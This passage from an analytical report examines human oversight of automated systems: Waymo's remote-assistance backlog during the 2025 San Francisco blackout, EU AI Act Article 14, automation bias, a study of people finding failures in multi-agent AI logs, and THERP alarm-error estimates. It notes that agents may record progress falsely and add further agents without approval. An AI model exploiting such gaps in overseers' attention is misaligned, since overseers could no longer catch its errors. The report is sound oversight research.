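The FAA would consider each proposal to fly several drones individually, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes situations in which one supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones, for example after the system had passed a particular validation check. The experts it cites found the FAA proposal's distinctions about supervision inconsistent in places.

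Case-by-case review makes sense when fan-out varies so much, but it depends heavily on which evidence the applicant chooses to submit. A company could show that a coordinator handles 20 drones comfortably on an ordinary day without showing what happens when a storm or a lost radio link affects all 20. Fleet size is also a poor guide to each coordinator's workload. A coordinator who shares 100 drones equally with 19 others supervises five, far fewer than the sole coordinator of a 40-drone fleet.

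Industry groups and drone operators objected that the proposal would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground operations that rely on skilled pilots with direct control. They have a good point about a single drone, which a skilled pilot may be able to save. Human intervention protects a large fleet much less, because a pilot can fly only one drone at a time while the rest wait. The FAA would therefore learn more from evidence of what each drone does when no one responds to it. A drone that can reliably land itself somewhere safe gives the coordinator far more time, much as NuScale's reactors give their operators 72 hours.

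In the European Union, a company usually needs authorisation from a national aviation authority for higher-risk drone flights, including most flights beyond visual line of sight. It generally supports its application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which considers the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Riskier operations face stricter requirements for equipment, procedures and crew. European authorities therefore start from the risk of the particular operation, while Part 108 would rely more on standard categories of permit and certificate. Under either approach, regulators could ask for a trial in which many drones need help at once.

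## The 2025 San Francisco blackout and Waymo's remote staff

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left traffic signals dark. Hundreds of robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, encountered these signals. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. That evening the requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited for replies in junctions and traffic lanes.

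### The confirmation check

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote staff advise the car on the safest action, and the car typically then proceeds. The staff do not steer, and California's rules call them remote assistants, as distinct from remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time.

The check relies on someone answering quickly, because a car may stay where it is until it gets an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they worked during smaller outages. The assumption that someone would answer quickly was probably sound for a small fleet, but growth alone was enough to make it false. By December 2025 Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

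The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, though Waymo's account doesn't include how many of those crossings involved a check. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's elected supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the cars had coped at first, then sent more and more requests as the blackout lasted into the evening.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, in which the mobile network failed along with the power and the cars lost contact with their base. Some cars may have lost contact, but a car without a connection can't add to a backlog of requests. Waymo also says it later directed its fleet to pull over, which would have required a working link to most of the cars.

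### Delays and conflicting counts

The best record of the effects is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission regulates robotaxi passenger services alongside the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic; firefighters have to move it |
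| 5.14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
| 5.28 | Staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5.32 | Firefighters leave for another fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5.43 | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo blocking the street near that fire |
| 5.53 | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5.55 | Waymo suspends service; staff call again to ask when someone will move the car blocking the ambulance |
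| 6 to 8 | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and another Waymo delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes.

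Published counts of the stuck cars differ because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymos operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Occasions when one of them stopped for more than two minutes |
| 63 or 64 | Stops that ended with someone retrieving the car by hand |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city, compared with six the previous Saturday |

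Waymo's figures show that its robotaxis stalled over 1,500 times, an average of almost two stops per car, although the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo said that 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on. The remaining 4% is about 64 stops. SFMTA gives 64 as the maximum number of retrievals, and SFCTA reports at least 63. CBS News gives 63 as the number of cars stopped in junctions and says most others parked, which leaves out the much larger number that blocked traffic for a while and then moved. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site that summarises an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, gives rounded figures of nearly 1,600 stops and about 60 retrievals.

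The 1,593 stops probably include some cars that were simply stuck in traffic. Waymo says separating these out would take expert review. The 42 incidents are an undercount, because city staff had more urgent work than reporting them.

Neither figure measures how long the cars stood still. A three-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once, though only the longer one is likely to delay an ambulance for long. Waymo gave the commission more detail but claimed confidentiality for it, so the city could not see how long the stops lasted or where they happened.

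### Seventy people and a growing queue

Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people were available at any time to help its fleet, according to CBS News. The Voice of San Francisco describes 70 as the size of the entire team, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, which would mean fewer on each shift. Waymo declined to give the ratio of staff to cars. Seventy people for 2,500 cars is about 36 cars each, but we can't infer from this, or from other estimates of fan-out, what happens when many cars need help at once.

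An illustrative example shows how such a team falls behind. Suppose that 70 staff each clear one request a minute, and 100 requests arrive every minute for half an hour. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so 900 requests are waiting at the end. If staff answer them in order, a new request waits about 13 minutes. In general, if λ requests arrive each minute and staff can clear μ, then after *t* minutes

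$$\text{wait for a new request} = \frac{(\lambda-\mu)\,t}{\mu}$$

Small changes make a large difference once λ is greater than μ.

| Requests a minute | Staff time per request | Waiting after half an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute | Almost none | Almost none |
| 100 | 1 minute | 900 | 13 minutes |
| 130 | 1 minute | 1,800 | 26 minutes |
| 100 | 1½ minutes | 1,600 | 34 minutes |

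The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests drop from 100 a minute to 60, the 70 staff shorten the queue by only ten a minute and need an hour and a half to clear a backlog of 900 requests.

A company that staffs for average demand has little warning of this, because in a blackout the requests all have the same cause. Suppose the same fleet normally sends 35 requests a minute, each independent of the others. Seventy staff can handle twice that, and more than 70 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once in 30 years. After years of normal operation, the company would have reason to think the team was, if anything, too big.

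The example can't be a reconstruction of 20 December, because it has 900 requests waiting and there were only 829 cars in the area. A car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach another dark signal and send a second request. If all 829 cars had asked at once, 70 people spending a minute on each request could have answered them all within 12 minutes. The ambulance and the public transport vehicle each lost about 40 minutes, so a staff shortage alone doesn't explain the worst delays. Requests may have taken longer than a minute, fewer than 70 people may have been free for San Francisco, or some cars may have been unable to move even after an answer.

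### How easy questions became a hard problem

A remote assistant can easily help a robotaxi through one junction where the traffic lights are out. If that help comes ten minutes late, other cars have boxed the robotaxi in, and the assistant has to guide it through a traffic jam that the robotaxi helped to cause. That takes longer, so the next robotaxi waits longer too.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose three are stuck in a line and the one at the front was the last to request help. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive will first advise the two behind, which can't move and will probably have to request help again. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests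 elsewhere in the industry, and warned that they could cause greater delays than a lack of staff alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company has since introduced a kind of triage.

Each assistant was also answering a question about one car, when the more important question was whether the fleet should be on the road at all. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company's practice was to let passengers finish their trips, so it did not suspend service immediately. Power also came back later than the power company had forecast. GSMinfo reports that Waymo suspended service only after Mayor Daniel Lurie texted its co-chief executive. A rule to stop new trips once the queue reached a set length would not have depended on a repair forecast or a text from the mayor.

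The hotline was supposed to be a second way to get a car moved, but Waymo said that the surge in requests delayed those calls too. Counting the hotline as separate protection would have been the same mistake as counting two tank alarms separately when the same busy operator answers both. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls and got an effective response only after a text from the mayor.

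Police and firefighters then had to deal with some of the cars themselves. They were already busy because the blackout had raised emergency calls by about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo.

### Waymo's remedy and the alternatives

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars need answers from remote staff. It gives the cars information about regional outages, so that a car can treat a dark signal as part of a known power cut and cross with less hesitation. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Cooper said the company now keeps a line open to the city during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

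Reducing requests is an efficient way to deal with a queue. In the example, cutting them by 30% would help as much as hiring 43% more staff. But the checks guarded against a car misjudging a junction, and without them a misjudgement could cause a collision instead of a delay. That risk depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, a figure missing from Waymo's account. The remedy also applies only to power cuts.

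Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make companies keep backup staff for catastrophic failures. She argues that remote staff exist for times when the automation doesn't respond as it should. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, also called for a workforce that could expand in an emergency. A reserve would shorten the queue, but its members would rarely do the work, so Bainbridge's point about skills fading without use would apply to them.

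Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants regulators to require proof that a company can handle an earthquake. The company could meet that requirement by adding staff or by making cars that need less help. Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Such requirements would have addressed Waymo's problem directly, because an assumption that held for a small fleet went unquestioned as the fleet grew.

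Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars already depend too much on people. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had insisted on one. It is odd to blame regulators, because Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks itself. Riggs's point about pulling over is stronger, because a slow answer from remote staff does much less harm if the car can clear a junction by itself.

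Smith wants standards to specify what counts as a safe way to stop. In the industry's classification, a level 4 car can reach a safe stop without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. He says a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane until someone advises it should arguably count as level 3. California's rules define the safe state as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car standing in the middle of a junction could fit that description. Smith also wants companies to manage the fleet as one system and to plan with local officials for times when remote staff and retrieval crews are overwhelmed.

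These proposals are mostly compatible. The most urgent is probably making cars able to get out of the way without help, because that would still be useful if the remote staff were overloaded or out of contact. But a company's claim that its cars can do this is another assumption, so Koopman's demand for proof would apply to it too.

### What regulators have required since

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. It had published a first draft a year earlier, before the blackout, and a 2024 law already called for some of the emergency provisions, so the rules are only partly a response to that evening. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on it:

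- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When local officials declare an area off limits in an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

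The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

The 30-second rule should prevent another 53-minute call, at least if companies staff the hotline separately from the queue of cars, but a car can remain stuck after someone answers the phone. The two-minute rule similarly covers only the company's instruction to the fleet, which a car that is boxed in or waiting for advice may be unable to follow. On 20 December, the city told companies to avoid the second fire, and 11 minutes later a dispatcher called to get a Waymo moved from a nearby street.

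The DMV's announcement mentions no minimum number of remote staff. Instead, each company must submit a safety case, and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to describe what triggers a request for remote assistance and how long a response takes. An average from an ordinary week would reveal almost nothing about response times during a blackout, so it matters a great deal whether DMV reviewers ask for the figure during a surge. They can request more information and consult outside experts. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV must find that a car poses no "unreasonable risk" before commercial deployment, but that the rules do not define the term.

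The new reports of immobilised cars may also leave out most long stops like those on 20 December. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* connects immobilisation with manual intervention, such as a person getting in to drive the car away. On that reading, the reports would cover the 64 or so retrievals that day but not the other 1,500 long stops.

San Francisco asked the utilities commission to go further by working with the DMV to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets. Companies would share data on stoppages, rehearse the plans with city agencies (on the road if requested), and update the plans as their fleets grew. The DMV's rules leave the commission's own requirements unchanged.

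Federal regulators have done less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has called on companies to stop their cars getting in the way of rescuers, GSMinfo reports. It already requires companies to report crashes, but a car can block an ambulance without crashing. For nearly ten years it has also encouraged them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which don't need its approval. Neither measure amounts to the federal regulation of remote operations that Cummings wanted.

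### Later stoppages

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped their passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune*. One passenger read on the car's screen that staff should arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone, according to The Republic. Five minutes may be a fair estimate when one car breaks down, but it is far too short when a hundred stop at once.

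Waymo's remedy would not have helped in Wuhan, because the trouble seems to have come from Baidu's own system rather than from a situation the cars could have handled on their own. China also responded much more strongly than the United States did. Its authorities suspended new permits for level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

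In San Francisco, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, three days after the state's new emergency provisions took effect. Some ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Advice from a remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery, so after a long enough delay, a car that staff could have helped remotely can end up needing a tow. In November, several more stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

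Waymo has grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to GSMinfo. If about 70 remote staff were still on duty at a time, each would cover 57 cars instead of 36. Mahmood said Waymo had committed to hiring more, but at the hearing the company would not say when it could respond faster.

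## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Its scope is wider than that of California's rules on remote assistance, which cover one kind of machine. Article 14 sets out what the overseer must be able to do, and Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

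### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.

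The law particularly emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore left with the problems that engineers could not remove, an arrangement Bainbridge criticised in 1983.

Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and each item depends on an assumption about the operator.

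| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | A person watching a mostly reliable system will notice when it goes wrong |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Awareness will change what the person does |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The explanations will make sense under pressure |
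| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | The person will recognise a bad output and have time to replace it |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The person will act in time, and a safe state exists |

The last assumption, that a person can stop the system safely, depends as much on the machine as on the person. A robotaxi that stops in a junction may be blocking an ambulance. An overseer might stop a purchasing program after it has cancelled one order but before it has placed the replacement.

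The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two reviewers who see the same blurred image and know that the software found a match may make the same mistake, so the second reviewer adds less protection than it seems.

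### Who decides how many systems one person oversees

Article 14 refers to "the high-risk AI system" in the singular. It contains no staffing numbers apart from the two-person check, and it does not mention simultaneous faults or one person overseeing several systems. A company could buy 30 systems that each comply and name the same person to oversee them all. Checking each system's compliance separately would not reveal the problem.

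The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues to share the work, but the article sets no staffing level. The next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, as activeMind.legal's *Article 26* shows.

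VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the Act, says in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that providers must verify oversight as part of their risk management and assess it in the technical documentation. Deployers must suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

This division of duties leaves a gap because the provider knows most about how the system fails, but the deployer decides how much else the overseer has to do. If the provider tests one person watching one system and the deployer assigns 30 systems to each overseer, nobody has tested the arrangement in use. A provider could narrow the gap by stating a maximum number of systems per overseer in its instructions, which the deployer would have a duty to follow.

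### The timetable and the draft standard

The AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of those duties were due to start on 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

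Providers will be able to use harmonised standards to help show that they comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector. Such a general standard is unlikely to set a single limit, for every job, on how many systems one person can oversee.

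DIN, the German standards body, published the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* in August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. Its contents list includes clauses on reaction time, on overload and conflict, on cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time, and on "Testing for automation bias". The headings do not show whether providers must test real users, how many they would need to test, or what result would count as a pass.

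The draft also distinguishes three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Someone who monitors continuously has to notice problems unaided. Someone who responds to alerts depends on the system to detect problems, and may get many alerts at once. A reviewer has more time to think, but the harm may already have happened.

### Automation bias

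Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It may explain why the maritime students made more mistakes when their support tool gave them the answer. However, NASA's Orion pilots usually succeeded even when their software could report a false cause.

Operators may find a system harder to check as it improves. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that operators pay less attention to a system that is usually right and are then less prepared when it fails. Explanations do not always help, and can increase over-reliance if they are hard to follow or merely make an output sound more plausible.

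Article 14 requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes how an auditor could turn this into a checklist item that is met once someone has told the overseer about the bias. A short training course would satisfy that item even if the overseer went on approving everything.

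Spain's AI supervision agency suggests a better check in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). In a "forced error" mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs during testing or training, and the deployer analyses how the future overseers respond. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right dose.

Such a test should also count how often people override correct outputs. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 30 of the 50, but also replaces 48 of the 950 correct decisions with wrong ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 68, so approving everything would have produced a better result. An overseer who often rejects a system's output is therefore not necessarily doing a better job than one who always accepts it, even though the second may be biased.

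The insulin example also has only one error. If a faulty software update made the doses wrong for 40 patients on the same morning, the doctor would have to correct them all in time, and ideally realise that the errors had a common cause. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. A doctor who had to approve 300 doses in an eight-hour day without breaks would have 96 seconds for each. Testing the doctor on one dose with no time limit would not show whether 96 seconds is enough.

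### Finding failures in a team of AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, often using tools such as a web browser, instead of producing a single answer. Several agents can divide a task among themselves. Article 14 would apply to agents only as part of a high-risk system, but supervising them poses the same problem either way.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could find failures in the records of such a team. The 12 participants had all developed multi-agent systems. Each examined two runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others that search the web, read files, write code and run it. Every run had ended with a wrong answer to a research question, such as how many more dog questions than owner questions a table in a journal article contained.

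Participants had 20 minutes for each run. They examined one run with a tool that showed the agents' log in chronological order, and the other with DiLLS, which summarises the run in layers, from the overall plan down to individual operations, and marks which parts succeeded or failed. Three people examined each run with each tool.

| | Chronological log | Layered summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
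| Share of identified failures found by all three people | 20% | 58% |
| Share found by only one of the three | 50% | 17% |
| Average confidence, out of five | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The summaries helped most with failures that are easy to miss when reading one log entry at a time, such as an impractical plan or a planned step the agents had skipped. The gains in failures found and in confidence were statistically significant.

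The agreement figures give a rough idea of how much one overseer would miss. The average person found about 57% of the failures that the three people found between them when using the chronological log, and about 80% when using the summaries. The true shares would be lower if all three missed some failures.

Part of the improvement in agreement may have come from the software directing everyone to the same places. A language model writes the summaries, so if it marked a failed step as complete, all three people might confidently overlook that step. One participant noticed that the agents had recorded progress even though a revised plan had again failed to get the information they needed. She found the reason by checking the details, which an overseer with more runs to examine might not have time to do.

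These participants also had an easier job than a live overseer. They knew the answer was wrong, and they were reviewing a finished run, so they did not have to stop anything. At 20 minutes a run, one person could review three runs an hour. If a company's agents completed 100 runs an hour, it would need at least 34 people working without a break to review them all.

A company could have people review only the runs that software flags, but it would have to decide what to flag. A developer whom Sheng and colleagues interviewed before the experiment pointed out that later actions can make up for one that failed. An alert for every failed action could therefore make the important failures easy to miss, as happened with the high-priority alarms at Milford Haven.

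### The span of supervision in military command

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating systems, and examined whether they would work for AI agents in military command. They argue that effective oversight requires a person to have a manageable number of agents to supervise, an accurate understanding of what those agents are doing and are likely to do next, and the authority and time to intervene. They cite earlier research in which performance declined when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions.

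In one scenario, a system continually reassigns tasks as the status of military units changes. The number of decisions each officer must check depends on how fast the system produces them rather than on how many officers are available. Officers therefore have the least time for each decision when the operation is busiest. Agents may also bring in more agents after the system has been approved, so the number an officer oversees can grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

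Approval rates are a poor measure of whether the officers are still checking. Suppose 1% of the system's recommendations are wrong. An officer who catches every mistake and rejects nothing else will approve 99%, while one who approves everything without reading it will approve 100%. Over 200 recommendations, they differ by about two rejections. Richard and colleagues want organisations to record when operators reject recommendations and why. Planting errors in exercises would distinguish the two officers much faster, because only the careful one would catch them.

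Richard and colleagues give good reasons to limit how much one person supervises, but they do not propose a maximum, so a deployer cannot tell from their paper whether the limit should be three agents or 30. They identify supervision as a problem but leave its assessment to future work, since it would require experiments with people and a stable measure of how well the system itself performs.

### Flexible wording and missing evidence

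There is a good case for the open wording of Article 14. Langer and colleagues point out that someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may need to stay alert for long periods, while someone reviewing hiring decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. One detailed rule would suit neither job well. Testing oversight through experiments with real overseers also requires specialists, and a company might have to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Small businesses might give up on useful systems because they could not afford the tests.

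But the open wording also makes it easy to comply on paper. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could later defend whatever it had done as the best option available. A sceptic could go further and argue that Article 14 requires people to do a job that nobody has shown they can do.

That objection goes too far when applied to someone who checks one decision at a time, knows the subject and has enough time. It is much stronger for someone who supervises many fast agents. The DiLLS participants were experienced developers with better tools and a finished run to examine, and they probably still missed some failures. We should not assume that an ordinary overseer could find failures in live operation, across many runs, and stop the right agent in time.

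Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using experiments where a checklist does not give a clear enough answer. A checklist would almost never give a clear enough answer about a person supervising many agents, because it can confirm that a stop button exists but not that the person will press it in time. The NRC's validation of nuclear control rooms shows that flexible rules can still require tests with real crews.

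Regulators could ask for similar evidence without changing Article 14, which already requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A provider has little basis for claiming that they can if it has never watched anyone oversee the system at a realistic workload.

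## Ways to test an operator assumption before approval

A regulator who doubts an operator assumption can ask specialists to estimate how often operators will fail, have operators attempt the task in a trial, or look at records from a system already in use. An estimate can cover hundreds of failures but depends heavily on judgement. A trial shows what operators do, but only in the few situations tested. Records come from real work but may not include the rare event that worries the regulator.

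### Estimating missed alarms

Human reliability analysis assigns a probability of failure to each human action in a risk calculation. Its best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft published for comment in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, Swain and Guttmann modelled how operators respond when several alarms sound almost at once.

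The model takes the alarms in the order in which the operator attends to them. The operator fails to act on the first alarm one time in 10,000 and on the second one time in 1,000. The chance then doubles with each alarm until it reaches about one in four at the tenth, and it stays there for any others. For alarm number *i*:

$$P_i = \begin{cases} 0.0001 & i = 1 \\ 0.001 \times 2^{\,i-2} & 2 \le i \le 10 \\ 0.25 & i > 10 \end{cases}$$

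An analyst rarely knows which alarm the operator will turn to first, so Swain and Guttmann average these values to estimate the chance of missing any particular alarm.

| Alarms sounding together | Chance of failing to act on a particular alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 2% |
| 9 | 3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11 to 15 | 10% |
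| 16 to 20 | 15% |
| 21 to 40 | 20% |
| More than 40 | 25% |

By these figures, an operator who faces 40 alarms will fail to respond to about eight of them. Process-safety analysts usually assume a failure rate of one in ten for an alarm, which corresponds to 11 to 15 alarms at once.

Swain and Guttmann called the model speculative. They had no data on how often operators miss a single alarm, so one in 10,000 was their best guess at the order of magnitude. They doubled the chance with each later alarm, instead of multiplying it by ten, because they expected a burst of alarms to make operators more alert. They capped it at one in four, their general figure for errors under high stress. They gave the estimates an uncertainty of a factor of ten in each direction, so the true value for ten alarms could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%.

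The table also understates the chance of failure, because it covers only whether the operator starts to respond to the alarm. The analyst has to estimate separately how often the response will be wrong. An operator who silences an alarm without acting on it is unlikely to come back to it, since its light stays on among 20 or more others. Swain and Guttmann estimate a 5% chance that the operator will notice the light at each hourly check of the panel, or 19% over four hours.

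The model counts a group of alarms as one if trained operators would treat the group as a unit. In a cascade, an analyst could therefore count 40 alarms as four groups and reduce the estimate from 20% to 0.2%. But operators can treat alarms as a unit only if they see the connection between them, and Swain and Guttmann themselves cite Three Mile Island as evidence that they may not see it.

The model's probabilities were considered adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, which is a reasonable use. A regulator can infer from the model that ten simultaneous alarms are much worse than two, but should not approve a plant because an analyst calculated a probability of 5% instead of 10%.

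### When one error makes another more likely

Many risk calculations include several human actions in a row. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that even the first reactor safety study did not treat human failures as independent. In THERP, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Let *k* be the chance of failing the second task when the first has no influence on it. The table shows the results for two errors that each have a probability of 0.01.

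| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | With *k* = 0.01 | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Changing only the level from zero to high makes the calculated probability of the double error 50 times higher.

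Swain and Guttmann assume moderate dependence between two operators who watch the same panels. If ten alarms sound and each operator alone would miss a particular one 5% of the time, both will miss it about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent.

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's dependence levels never had a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. They tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. On a percentage scale where THERP's high dependence is 50%, their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%.

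These estimates are very rough. One of the two 100% values came from a single student who failed both actions. Yang and Park also assumed that without any influence from the first action, students would fail the second only 0.1% of the time. In one pair, students failed the second action about a third of the time overall, and using that rate instead of 0.1% would lower the estimated dependence from 53% to about 30%. The overall rate may already include some dependence, so 30% could be too low, but part of the apparent dependence may just reflect a difficult task. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and are adding more data.

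The NRC has developed a newer method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). It published a version for nuclear risk assessments in 2020 and the general methodology in 2021. The analyst works out how a failure at one action would change the circumstances of later ones. In the earlier example of a tank with two alarms, the connection would be the operator, who has to answer both during the same flood. Explaining the connection is better than choosing a level because the designer may then be able to remove the connection, for example by sending the second alarm to someone else. The analyst still needs evidence for the probabilities.

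### Checking the estimates

A regulator would like to know whether human reliability analysis methods predict what crews do. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) used simulator examination results to assess whether one procedure's estimates were conservative, meaning they erred on the side of caution. *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, 2006), a review for the NRC, compared common methods with good analytical practice, but an analyst can follow good practice and still predict the wrong failure rate.

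Small probabilities are especially hard to check because the errors hardly ever happen. Yang and Park analysed students' errors because professional operators rarely made any on the simplified simulator. To confirm THERP's figure of one in 10,000 for a single alarm, researchers would need about 30,000 attempts without a miss.

### What a trial can prove

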